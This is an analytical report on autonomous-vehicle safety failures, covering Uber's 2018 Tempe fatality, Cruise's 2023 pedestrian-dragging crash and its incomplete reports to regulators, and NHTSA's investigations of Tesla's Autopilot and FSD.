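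| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency for the first time. The car was already slowing, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left, the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

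The software used an object's previous positions and the usual goal of its type to predict its path. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane would normally follow the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. When a label lasted long enough for the software to record some new positions, it predicted that Herzberg would move along the left lane with the traffic.

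The software also wasn't designed to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label. The NTSB stresses the missing provision for jaywalkers, but the loss of tracking history seems at least as important. An object moving steadily sideways across a road will probably reach the next lane, whatever it is. Keeping the history would therefore help with any object the software has trouble identifying, while a jaywalking goal helps only with people it has already recognised.

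Jaywalking was not rare. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators for jaywalkers, but it had not properly designed its software to handle them. A person walking a bicycle across a wide road at night is less common, but the crossing was an edge case mainly because of how Uber had built the system.

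### The one-second delay

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it delayed its planned braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

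If the hazard was still there afterwards, the car braked up to the limits when doing so could prevent the collision. When it could not, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

Uber told investigators that the delay was there because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. To use invented numbers, suppose the software raises a false alarm every 100 miles and meets a real emergency every 100,000 miles. Over 100,000 miles, it raises 1,000 false alarms and one true one. If a one-second check removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, the car makes 100 needless emergency stops instead of 1,000, but it starts braking a second late in the real emergency. At 44 mph, the car travels about 65 feet in that second. A week of testing would clearly show the smoother ride but probably wouldn't include a real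 emergency.

The delay served safety as well as comfort, because needless hard stops can hurt people. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the Uber. The records don't show how many of these followed needless braking. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be reasonable in a system still under development, but it was rightly more critical of the rule against braking hard to soften a crash. A hazard that has persisted through a full second of checking is much less likely to be a false alarm, which weakens the case for gentle braking.

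Removing the delay alone would have helped Herzberg only modestly. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 73 feet from her when the delay began. Immediate braking at 0.71 g would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g and would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. The car had lost far more time in the 4.4 seconds before the delay, when the software had detected her but did not predict that she would cross its path.

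### The Volvo's own brakes

The Volvo came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had a stake in the result. But a British testing organisation, Thatcham Research, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy, and the car either avoided it or slowed significantly before hitting it.

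Early coverage tended to treat the two braking decisions as one. Connecticut Public (2018), reporting the preliminary findings, quoted Uber's aim of reducing "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". That explains the restrictions in Uber's own software. For the Volvo system, Uber and Volvo gave investigators technical reasons: the two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems within nine months of the crash by changing its radars' frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which braking commands took priority. It could presumably have done so earlier if it had considered a second braking system important enough.

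### Pressure for smooth rides and more miles

Uber's cars needed frequent help from their operators. In one week of March 2017, they averaged 0.67 miles between interventions on one Tempe loop. They averaged 2 miles between "bad experiences", Uber's term for hard braking, jerks and other behaviour that might startle a passenger (CityLab, 2018). *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayshi, 2018) reported from company documents that, a year later, Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. Waymo had reported nearly 5,600 miles per intervention in California. The companies may have counted interventions differently, but that could hardly explain a gap this large. Uber still planned to launch a service in Arizona by December 2018 (Fortune, 2018).

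In November 2018 Business Insider published an investigation based on internal documents and seven current and former employees. It found that leaders of the self-driving unit feared Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close it, and wanted to impress him on a demonstration ride planned for about April 2018. In November 2017 a product document set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a big demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving, but not the hard braking.

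*Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, by Brad Templeton, explains why such a target is dangerous. A car can't brake for everything that might be an obstacle, so its developers have to choose a threshold. They can make the ride smoother by improving the car's perception, so that it better separates drifting leaves from pedestrians, or by raising the threshold. Both lower the count of bad experiences, but raising the threshold, which takes much less work, also makes the car brake for fewer pedestrians.

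The evidence that the planned ride caused the braking change is circumstantial. In their email, the engineers gave a safety reason, that an emergency manoeuvre could endanger inattentive drivers nearby. The NTSB report does not mention the ride. At a staff meeting described in Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*, Khosrowshahi said the investigation did not truly reflect the unit, though he conceded that Uber had made mistakes. But the timing is suggestive. Uber had also stopped carrying passengers in its test cars that same November, so in the near future only its own staff and demonstration guests would benefit from a smoother ride.

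The pressure for test miles is better documented. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two employees, one watching the road and the other recording the car's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet. It told the NTSB that this let it put more test cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, kept two people in each car.

Uber gained extra test miles by removing one of the two people who could have stopped the car in a rare situation. This was capability work that made testing less safe, and it may not even have been good capability work, since some drivers complained that Uber was sending them around in circles and ignoring their feedback.

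### The human backstop

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance began six seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and lasted about five seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

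The National Transportation Safety Board named the inattention of the car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risk, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works, among the contributing factors. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Investigators had already found similar inattention among drivers using consumer driver assistance, and the board wrote in its report that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring. An emergency procedure that relies on one person staying alert through hours of monitoring is therefore weak, even if that person is also breaking the rules.

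Uber had reason to expect the problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings.

Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in safety management. The NTSB traced the failures in supervision and risk assessment to this "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona. The state required no application or safety plan for tests with an operator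 on board.

Five days before the crash, a manager named Robbie Miller warned senior executives that the software was dangerous and the operators poorly trained, The Information later reported. According to Fortune (2018), Miller wrote that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day" in February. The warning was clear and Miller was in a position to know, although that rate is hard to reconcile with the 37 crashes and incidents in Uber's records for the previous 18 months, unless Miller was also counting minor damage or manual driving.

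### What happened afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. The company closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed road testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It removed the one-second delay before braking, let the car brake hard to soften a crash, and quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up. It also left the Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera system sounded a chime if the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber created a separate safety department and let any employee ask for testing to stop. According to the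 NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had planned some of the technical changes before the crash.

Uber reran the crash in simulation with the new software, which identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is encouraging but not very surprising, since Uber already knew which crash the software had to avoid. The company also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. But a short loop at 25 mph is an easy test, and it gives little evidence of whether the car could have done without the delay at 45 mph.

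Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors did not charge the company. In September 2020, they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*).

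The self-driving unit never caught up. In a 2020 email excerpted on Slashdot, one of its managers told Khosrowshahi that the car "struggles with simple routes and simple maneuvers". That December, Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, co-founded by Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's project. Uber took a stake in Aurora and stopped developing its own self-driving cars.

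## Cruise's pedestrian crash in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, got much further than Uber. It began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. City officials complained that its cars blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. In August 2023, a week after the state approved a wider paid service, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, asked Cruise to halve its fleet. By October the company was again discussing expansion with the DMV.

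On 2 October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate the car. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the two reports' timelines and drew harsher conclusions about the engineering.

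### The first impact

At about 9:29 p.m. the empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets, and a human-driven Nissan was in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane in 2.6 seconds, entered the Nissan's lane and stopped there because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

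The Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was in its lane. Its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with California's traffic code, which calls for drivers to take care and slow down near a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan, and almost two seconds before they collided, those paths were consistent with a collision. But the software checked them only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own route.

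The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph without braking, carried her on its hood and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan's driver fled. By then the Cruise software was tracking her only intermittently. About half a second after she landed, the software commanded braking because an object it could not identify was in the road ahead. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her.

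Cruise described this impact as unavoidable. Exponent calculated that the car could have stopped short of her if its software had commanded braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in the lane at that moment, and no real system reacts instantly, so a car that began reacting only then would still have hit her, though perhaps more slowly. But the Nissan had struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, which left just over two seconds after the first collision to start braking in time.

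Exponent nevertheless wrote that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the first crash. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures for a computer that had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. It is a fair judgement about human drivers, who by Exponent's estimate need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and about another second to stop. Koopman's argument is stronger, because a car that braked whenever a vehicle struck someone in the next lane would have had time to stop without having to predict where the person would land.

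### Why the car moved again

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again and dragged the woman underneath it about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The Cruise car was carrying out a fallback stop, the manoeuvre by which a car that cannot continue brings itself to a halt. Ending such a stop at the roadside usually makes sense, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash or hold up an ambulance, but it is the wrong thing to do when a person is under the car. The industry calls the resulting state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that the engineering standard defines this only as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, which is less than the name suggests.

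Cruise's software decided whether to stop immediately or pull over partly by estimating what the car had hit and on which side. It treated anything that was not a motor vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so its failure to recognise the woman did not affect this decision. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact required the car to move to the outermost lane and stop there. The software located the impact from lidar tracks recorded just before contact, when the woman was so close to the car that the lidar could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. It therefore recorded a side impact.

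The car was already in the outermost lane, so the software should have kept it there. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software tried to move the car to a better place. If the software had interpreted the impact correctly, or if the map had been right, the car would presumably have stayed where it was.

A check designed for mechanical faults ended the dragging. The woman's body held back the left side of the car and made a wheel slip. After about four seconds of movement, the mismatch in wheel rotation put the car into a degraded mode, which brought it to a stop three seconds later. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The check limited the injury in a situation its designers had probably never considered.

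The car could have stayed still if it had recognised that the impact was frontal, that it had already reached the roadside, or that someone was underneath. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car had also just lost sight of a pedestrian right beside it, and a wheel had run over something. Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

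The software detected that the car had hit something that might be a person, so Cruise could have used a simpler safeguard, requiring the car to wait after any such collision until a human had looked. Cruise's remote assistance staff, contractors in Arizona, connected within about five seconds. One saw the woman "flung onto hood" in the slightly delayed video and heard the bumps, but the car was already pulling over.

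Koopman recommends a brief wait of this kind. Cars would then block a lane for longer after minor bumps, which San Francisco had been complaining about. Koopman suggests that those complaints may have influenced the design, though neither investigation establishes this. Waiting still seems worthwhile, because collisions are infrequent and a few minutes of blocked traffic is a minor harm compared with the risk of driving over someone.

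### The "edge case" and the average

The next day, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether the company should ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case". It was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles.

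Cruise had been publicising that record for months. In April 2023 it published a comparison of its first million driverless miles with human driving in similar conditions, reporting 54% fewer collisions overall, 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury, and 92% fewer in which its own car was the main cause. A 2024 comparison with San Francisco's ride-hail drivers was much less favourable, so even the average was open to dispute.

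Even if Cruise's figures were right, they gave little information about rare, severe crashes. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have a crash with a serious injury or death about once in five million miles. With this crash, Cruise had had one in roughly that distance. The comparison is crude because the benchmark covers several cities and a single crash is compatible with a true rate several times higher or lower. But it does show that Cruise's record was too short to support Vogt's confidence.

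The crash was unusual, but Cruise's whole driverless fleet had the flaw it exposed. Any collision that left someone low on the ground in front of one of the cars might have produced the same response. The engineers could not use an average over past miles to decide how to treat this known fault.

### What Cruise told the regulators

A Cruise engineer reported the dragging in an internal chat at 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, and more than 100 employees knew of it before the company briefed officials that day. In notes for one briefing, a company lawyer called it the "biggest issue". Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed everything and wait for questions.

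Three of the audiences had power over Cruise's business. The DMV controlled its driverless permits, the California Public Utilities Commission regulated its paid rides, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversaw vehicle safety at the federal level. Quinn Emanuel reconstructed what each audience received.

| Audience | Video | Did Cruise mention the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
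| Reporters, 3 October | A clip ending around the moment of impact | No; it said the car had stopped immediately |
| Mayor's office, 3 October | Full video, over a poor connection | No |
| NHTSA, 3 October | Interrupted at the meeting; Cruise sent the full file that afternoon | No |
| DMV, 3 October | Disputed; Cruise sent the full file on 13 October | No |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3 October | Full video, several times | Yes, when officials asked |
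| Utilities commission, 3 October | None; Cruise says it offered, the commission's analyst denies it | No |

Cruise maintains that it played the full video for the DMV but had connection problems. California DMV (2023) stated in its suspension order that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that the DMV learned of the car's second movement from another agency. A forensic check of the presenter's computer did not resolve the dispute. Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video, but considered the question irrelevant because Cruise should have told the regulators about the dragging either way.

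The omissions in Cruise's written reports are harder to blame on a bad connection. NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the drafting mainly to a paralegal, who did not know about the dragging when preparing the first report. A senior lawyer and the communications director had to approve that report, which omitted the dragging, as did the second report a week later. Cruise included it in the third report, after General Motors had pressed for a fuller account.

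Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. That finding has some support, because Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, which a company hiding the dragging would hardly have done. On the other hand, one employee recalled hearing that colleagues were relieved the DMV had not noticed, with words to the effect of "we dodged a bullet". Cruise also kept telling reporters, for hours after its leaders knew otherwise, that the car had stopped immediately.

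Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor, observed that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. The Justice Department's inquiry, which Liedtke (2024) reported in January 2024, went further than Quinn Emanuel's. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

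In September, NHTSA had already announced a settlement over the incomplete reports. Cruise paid $1.5 million and, according to Insurance Journal's *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024), had to submit regular reports on its operations and meet with the agency every quarter. Cruise offered the utilities commission $75,000 and eventually paid $112,500. The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, a small fraction of what Cruise lost by taking its cars off the road.

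### Suspension and the national halt

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, three weeks after the crash. Its order cited two separate failures. The car had moved with a pedestrian underneath, which suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely to such incidents, and Cruise had not disclosed the movement. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) also lists misrepresentation of safety information as a legal ground. Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

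Koopman argues that the poor disclosure, more than the crash itself, was the main reason Cruise had to shut down. Quinn Emanuel similarly called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". The anger of DMV officials in the October meetings supports this view, but the order's first ground would have applied even if Cruise had been completely open. If the DMV had known on 3 October about the dragging, it might have suspended the permits sooner. With full disclosure, Cruise would probably still have been suspended, but for less time and with an easier return.

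Cruise halted driverless service across the country within days of the order. On 2 November it filed a software recall covering 950 vehicles. Cruise said the update would have kept the car still on 2 October. Vogt resigned later that month. On 14 December the company announced it was cutting 24% of its workforce. By the time Quinn Emanuel reported, 11 employees connected with the regulatory briefings had left.

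On paper, the software fix took one month, but regaining permission and public trust took far longer. Cruise returned to the road in 2024 with human drivers in its cars, but it never reopened its driverless taxi service.

### Why General Motors gave up

On 10 December 2024 General Motors announced it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since buying it in 2016. GM cited the considerable time and money needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive robotaxi market. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, added that running a taxi fleet was expensive and not GM's core business. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year. In February 2025 Cruise laid off about half of its remaining staff.

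GM did not give the crash as one of its reasons, and there is a good case that cost alone could have led to the same decision. Cruise lost about $1.9 billion in 2022, before the crash, and $2.7 billion in 2023. Ford shut down Argo AI in 2022 for similar reasons, without any comparable crash.

Yet the crash strengthened both of GM's stated reasons. It stopped Cruise's driverless service for more than a year, while the company kept paying engineers and collected almost no fares. Waymo's ridership grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the competition GM cited was a result of Cruise's shutdown. The crash probably explains the timing of GM's decision better than the decision itself. Without the crash, GM would still have faced years of losses, but it would have had a working service to weigh against them.

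GM moved the remaining work into its driver-assistance programme, as Ford had done.

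## Tesla: driver assistance that leaves the rare cases to the driver

Tesla sold driver assistance first and then set out to turn it into a robotaxi, the opposite of what Ford and General Motors did. Its basic system, Autopilot, keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD), which costs extra, also follows a route, changes lanes and makes turns. Despite its name, FSD needs a driver who watches the road at all times and takes over whenever the software can't handle a situation.

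This arrangement lets Tesla sell the software before solving the long tail. If FSD handles ordinary streets but not a flooded underpass, it may still be worth $99 a month to a customer, who has to take over at the underpass. By October 2025, about 12% of Tesla's fleet had paid-for FSD, and drivers had covered 6 billion miles with it, according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). That is more than 2,000 times the distance Tesla's robotaxi customers had travelled by July 2026, which was 2.5 million miles according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026).

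Whether this is a fair bargain for everyone else on the road depends on what drivers do when a rare case turns up.

### Crashes into stopped emergency vehicles

The federal regulator NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven Teslas using it had hit vehicles stopped at emergency scenes. A fire truck parked across a highway lane is rare for any one driver, but foreseeable. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analyses sixteen such crashes, including some into road maintenance trucks.

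In the crashes with video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact, or about 760 feet at 65 mph. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than one second before impact. None of the eleven drivers for whom NHTSA had detailed data took evasive action between five and two seconds before the crash.

All eleven drivers had their hands on the wheel. Nine had received no reminder to pay attention until the final minute, and four of those nine had received none at all during that stretch of Autopilot use. Most of these drivers passed the system's test for attention because it largely checked for hands on the wheel, which is poor evidence of where a driver is looking.

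NHTSA then reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. It excluded about half, mostly because another driver was at fault, there was too little data or Autopilot had been off. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Thirteen of those crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how much time drivers had in 109 of the frontal crashes. An attentive driver would have seen the hazard at least five seconds ahead in 59, and at least ten in 19. Drivers had less than two seconds' warning in only eight. In a group of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked in the last second.

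These numbers are convincing evidence that many of the drivers who crashed weren't watching. They are much weaker evidence about Tesla drivers in general, because a driver who notices the fire truck and steers round it isn't in the crash records. A report that Autopilot was on also doesn't establish that it caused the crash. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the driver in one fatal Texas crash had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

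NHTSA also could not calculate a reliable crash rate. Tesla mostly learns of crashes in which an airbag or another explosive safety device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. This weakens Tesla's defence too, since its published safety statistics generally count the same deployments.

Some of the crashes came from the handover. In 111 cases the driver seemed to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering by turning the wheel, while the cruise control kept the car moving. NHTSA examined 55 of these closely, and in 43 the car crashed within five seconds. Other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched its own steering off, which could discourage people from taking part in the driving.

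Tesla tells its customers that they are responsible for supervising the car. NHTSA responds that misuse doesn't rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable. This seems right for a product whose whole safety case depends on the driver. The operator in Uber's Tempe crash was a paid employee on camera and still looked away, so there is little reason to expect more attention from a customer driving home from work.

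### The recall and its review

In December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering every US model with Autopilot. The remedy was a software update meant to make the warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which functions were on. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

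NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the recalled cars had the update by the end of 2025. Changing drivers' behavior was harder than installing the update. NHTSA had identified 20 further crashes in cars with the update, and on the day it closed the investigation, it opened a review of whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) adds that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

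NHTSA's own tests are better evidence of whether the update worked than the twenty crashes among two million cars, because nobody knows how many crashes there would have been without the update. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that, with the cabin camera covered, the agency could find no difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2024) that "Tesla tried to do the least possible remedy". NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by late 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the review.

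The recall is an unusually clear example of safety work that adds no capability. Stricter warnings don't help the car recognise a fire truck. They also make the product more annoying to use, so a company that sells it as a way to make driving more relaxing has a reason to keep the warnings mild.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described taking a faultless Waymo ride around Palo Alto in about 2014 and thinking the technology was very close. He now attributes the delay to a "march of nines", in which a demonstration that works 90% of the time is the first nine and each further nine takes about as much work as the last. He estimates that Tesla got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in his five years there, with more to go.

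The idea that each nine takes constant work is an engineer's rule of thumb. Karpathy didn't say what the percentages measured, and he wasn't sure how many nines the team had gained. The rule is also more optimistic than fixing cases one at a time would suggest, because failures get harder to find as they get rarer. Keeping the work per nine constant therefore requires better simulation, repairs that each cover many cases, or a bigger fleet, and Tesla's fleet was growing.

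Even at constant cost, the returns shrink quickly. The second nine removes 9% of the original failures, the third 0.9%, and so on, all for the same effort. How much this matters depends on who is counting. Suppose a "failure" is a situation in which the car will crash unless someone steps in, and take some round mileages:

| Share of miles without a failure | One driver, 10,000 miles a year | 1,000 robotaxis, 100,000 miles a day in total | Supervised fleet, 10 million miles a day in total |
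|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | One a year | 10 a day | 1,000 a day |
| 99.999% | One in 10 years | One a day | 100 a day |
| 99.9999% | One in 100 years | One in 10 days | 10 a day |

At five nines, a typical owner could go ten years without needing to intervene, and would reasonably conclude that the car can drive itself. Across the supervised fleet, drivers would still need to intervene in time a hundred times a day.

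So an extra nine makes the software safer but gives the driver less reason to watch it, and the two effects can cancel out. If drivers at four nines miss 5% of failures, the supervised fleet has 50 crashes a day. If drivers trust the software so much after the next nine that they miss half of its failures, the fleet still has 50 crashes a day, and the engineers have made the product more comfortable but no safer.

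But once drivers miss more than a tenth of failures, they can't miss them ten times as often, so another nine of reliability must reduce crashes. In the example, the nine after that leaves at most 10 crashes a day even if every driver is asleep. The dangerous stretch is in the middle, where the software is good enough to make drivers less attentive but they still have to catch its failures.

The argument depends on how much drivers' attention falls as failures become rarer, and crash files can't establish that. They show that drivers missed hazards in plain view, but not how often the software had failed each driver beforehand. Measuring the effect would require comparing drivers whose systems fail at different rates, including all the drivers who didn't crash. The percentages in the example only illustrate what such a comparison would need to find.

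In the table, another nine of reliability takes a robotaxi operator from a crash every day to one every ten days, which may decide whether the service can operate. The owner of a supervised car would hardly notice the same tenfold improvement, from one failure in 10 years to one in 100. If the improvement cost the same in both cases, a company that sold only driver assistance would be tempted to stop early. Tesla has a commercial reason to continue because it also wants to run robotaxis.

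### Glare, fog and dust

In mid-2021 Tesla began removing radar from its driver assistance and relying on cameras alone. It also introduced software meant to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the software worked, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust.

By March 2026 NHTSA was examining nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to its report *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD did not detect the reduced visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA found more crashes in similar conditions, in which the software had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA thinks there may be others, because Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying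 crashes consistently.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla began work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA calls glare and fog "relatively common", but they became a long-tail problem for Tesla largely because of its choice of sensors. Relying on the driver to take over works especially badly in these conditions. A driver can in principle see a stopped fire truck without help from the car, but can't see how badly glare or fog has impaired the cameras, so may not know when to take over.

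NHTSA upgraded the investigation on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* (2026). In July, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. The agency does not appear to have closed the investigation or announced a recall since.

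One of the questions concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of what cameras alone can't do. The title suggests an argument for radar, but it doesn't establish what Tesla found. The document might describe a proposal that Tesla's engineers tested and rejected.

The other question is about Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert, which the company changed from red to yellow in 2024 while also removing the chime. There could be a decent reason for this, because people learn to ignore an alarm that goes off too often. But the change made the alert easier to miss in the same year that NHTSA opened its investigation into drivers not getting adequate warning. NHTSA also asked for every update that had reduced false braking in poor visibility, and for what Tesla had given up in return, a trade-off Uber had also faced in Tempe.

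The letter also lists public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and includes questions about their accuracy. Tesla had written that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". When a user asked about texting at the wheel, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". That reply is hard to reconcile with a safety case that depends on constant supervision, and drivers hear from Musk more often than they read the owner's manual.

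NHTSA has a separate investigation into FSD running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. When the investigation opened in October 2025, it covered 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to the news agency Xinhua.

### Tesla's case

Tesla relies on its customers' cars to address the long tail. In one of the statements in NHTSA's letter, the company says that a person might drive half a million miles in 50 years, while its fleet covers that distance every 3.5 minutes. It concludes that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare".

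The first half of the argument is strong. At that pace the fleet drives about 200 million miles a day, so it matches Waymo's total driverless mileage in less than a day and a half. A situation that arises once in a billion miles, which a test fleet might never encounter, would come up about every five days. If there are 100,000 such situations, Tesla's cars should encounter nearly all of them within a year.

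But driving through a rare situation doesn't ensure that the software learns to handle it. Humans do much of the driving, and those miles show how a person handled the scene but not necessarily what the software would have got wrong. A person or program also has to find the important few seconds in 200 million miles. Tesla had trouble consistently identifying even crashes that happened with FSD on, which should be among the easiest events to find. Even once a rare example is found, a system may fail to learn from it, as Mobileye argues about training on driving data in general.

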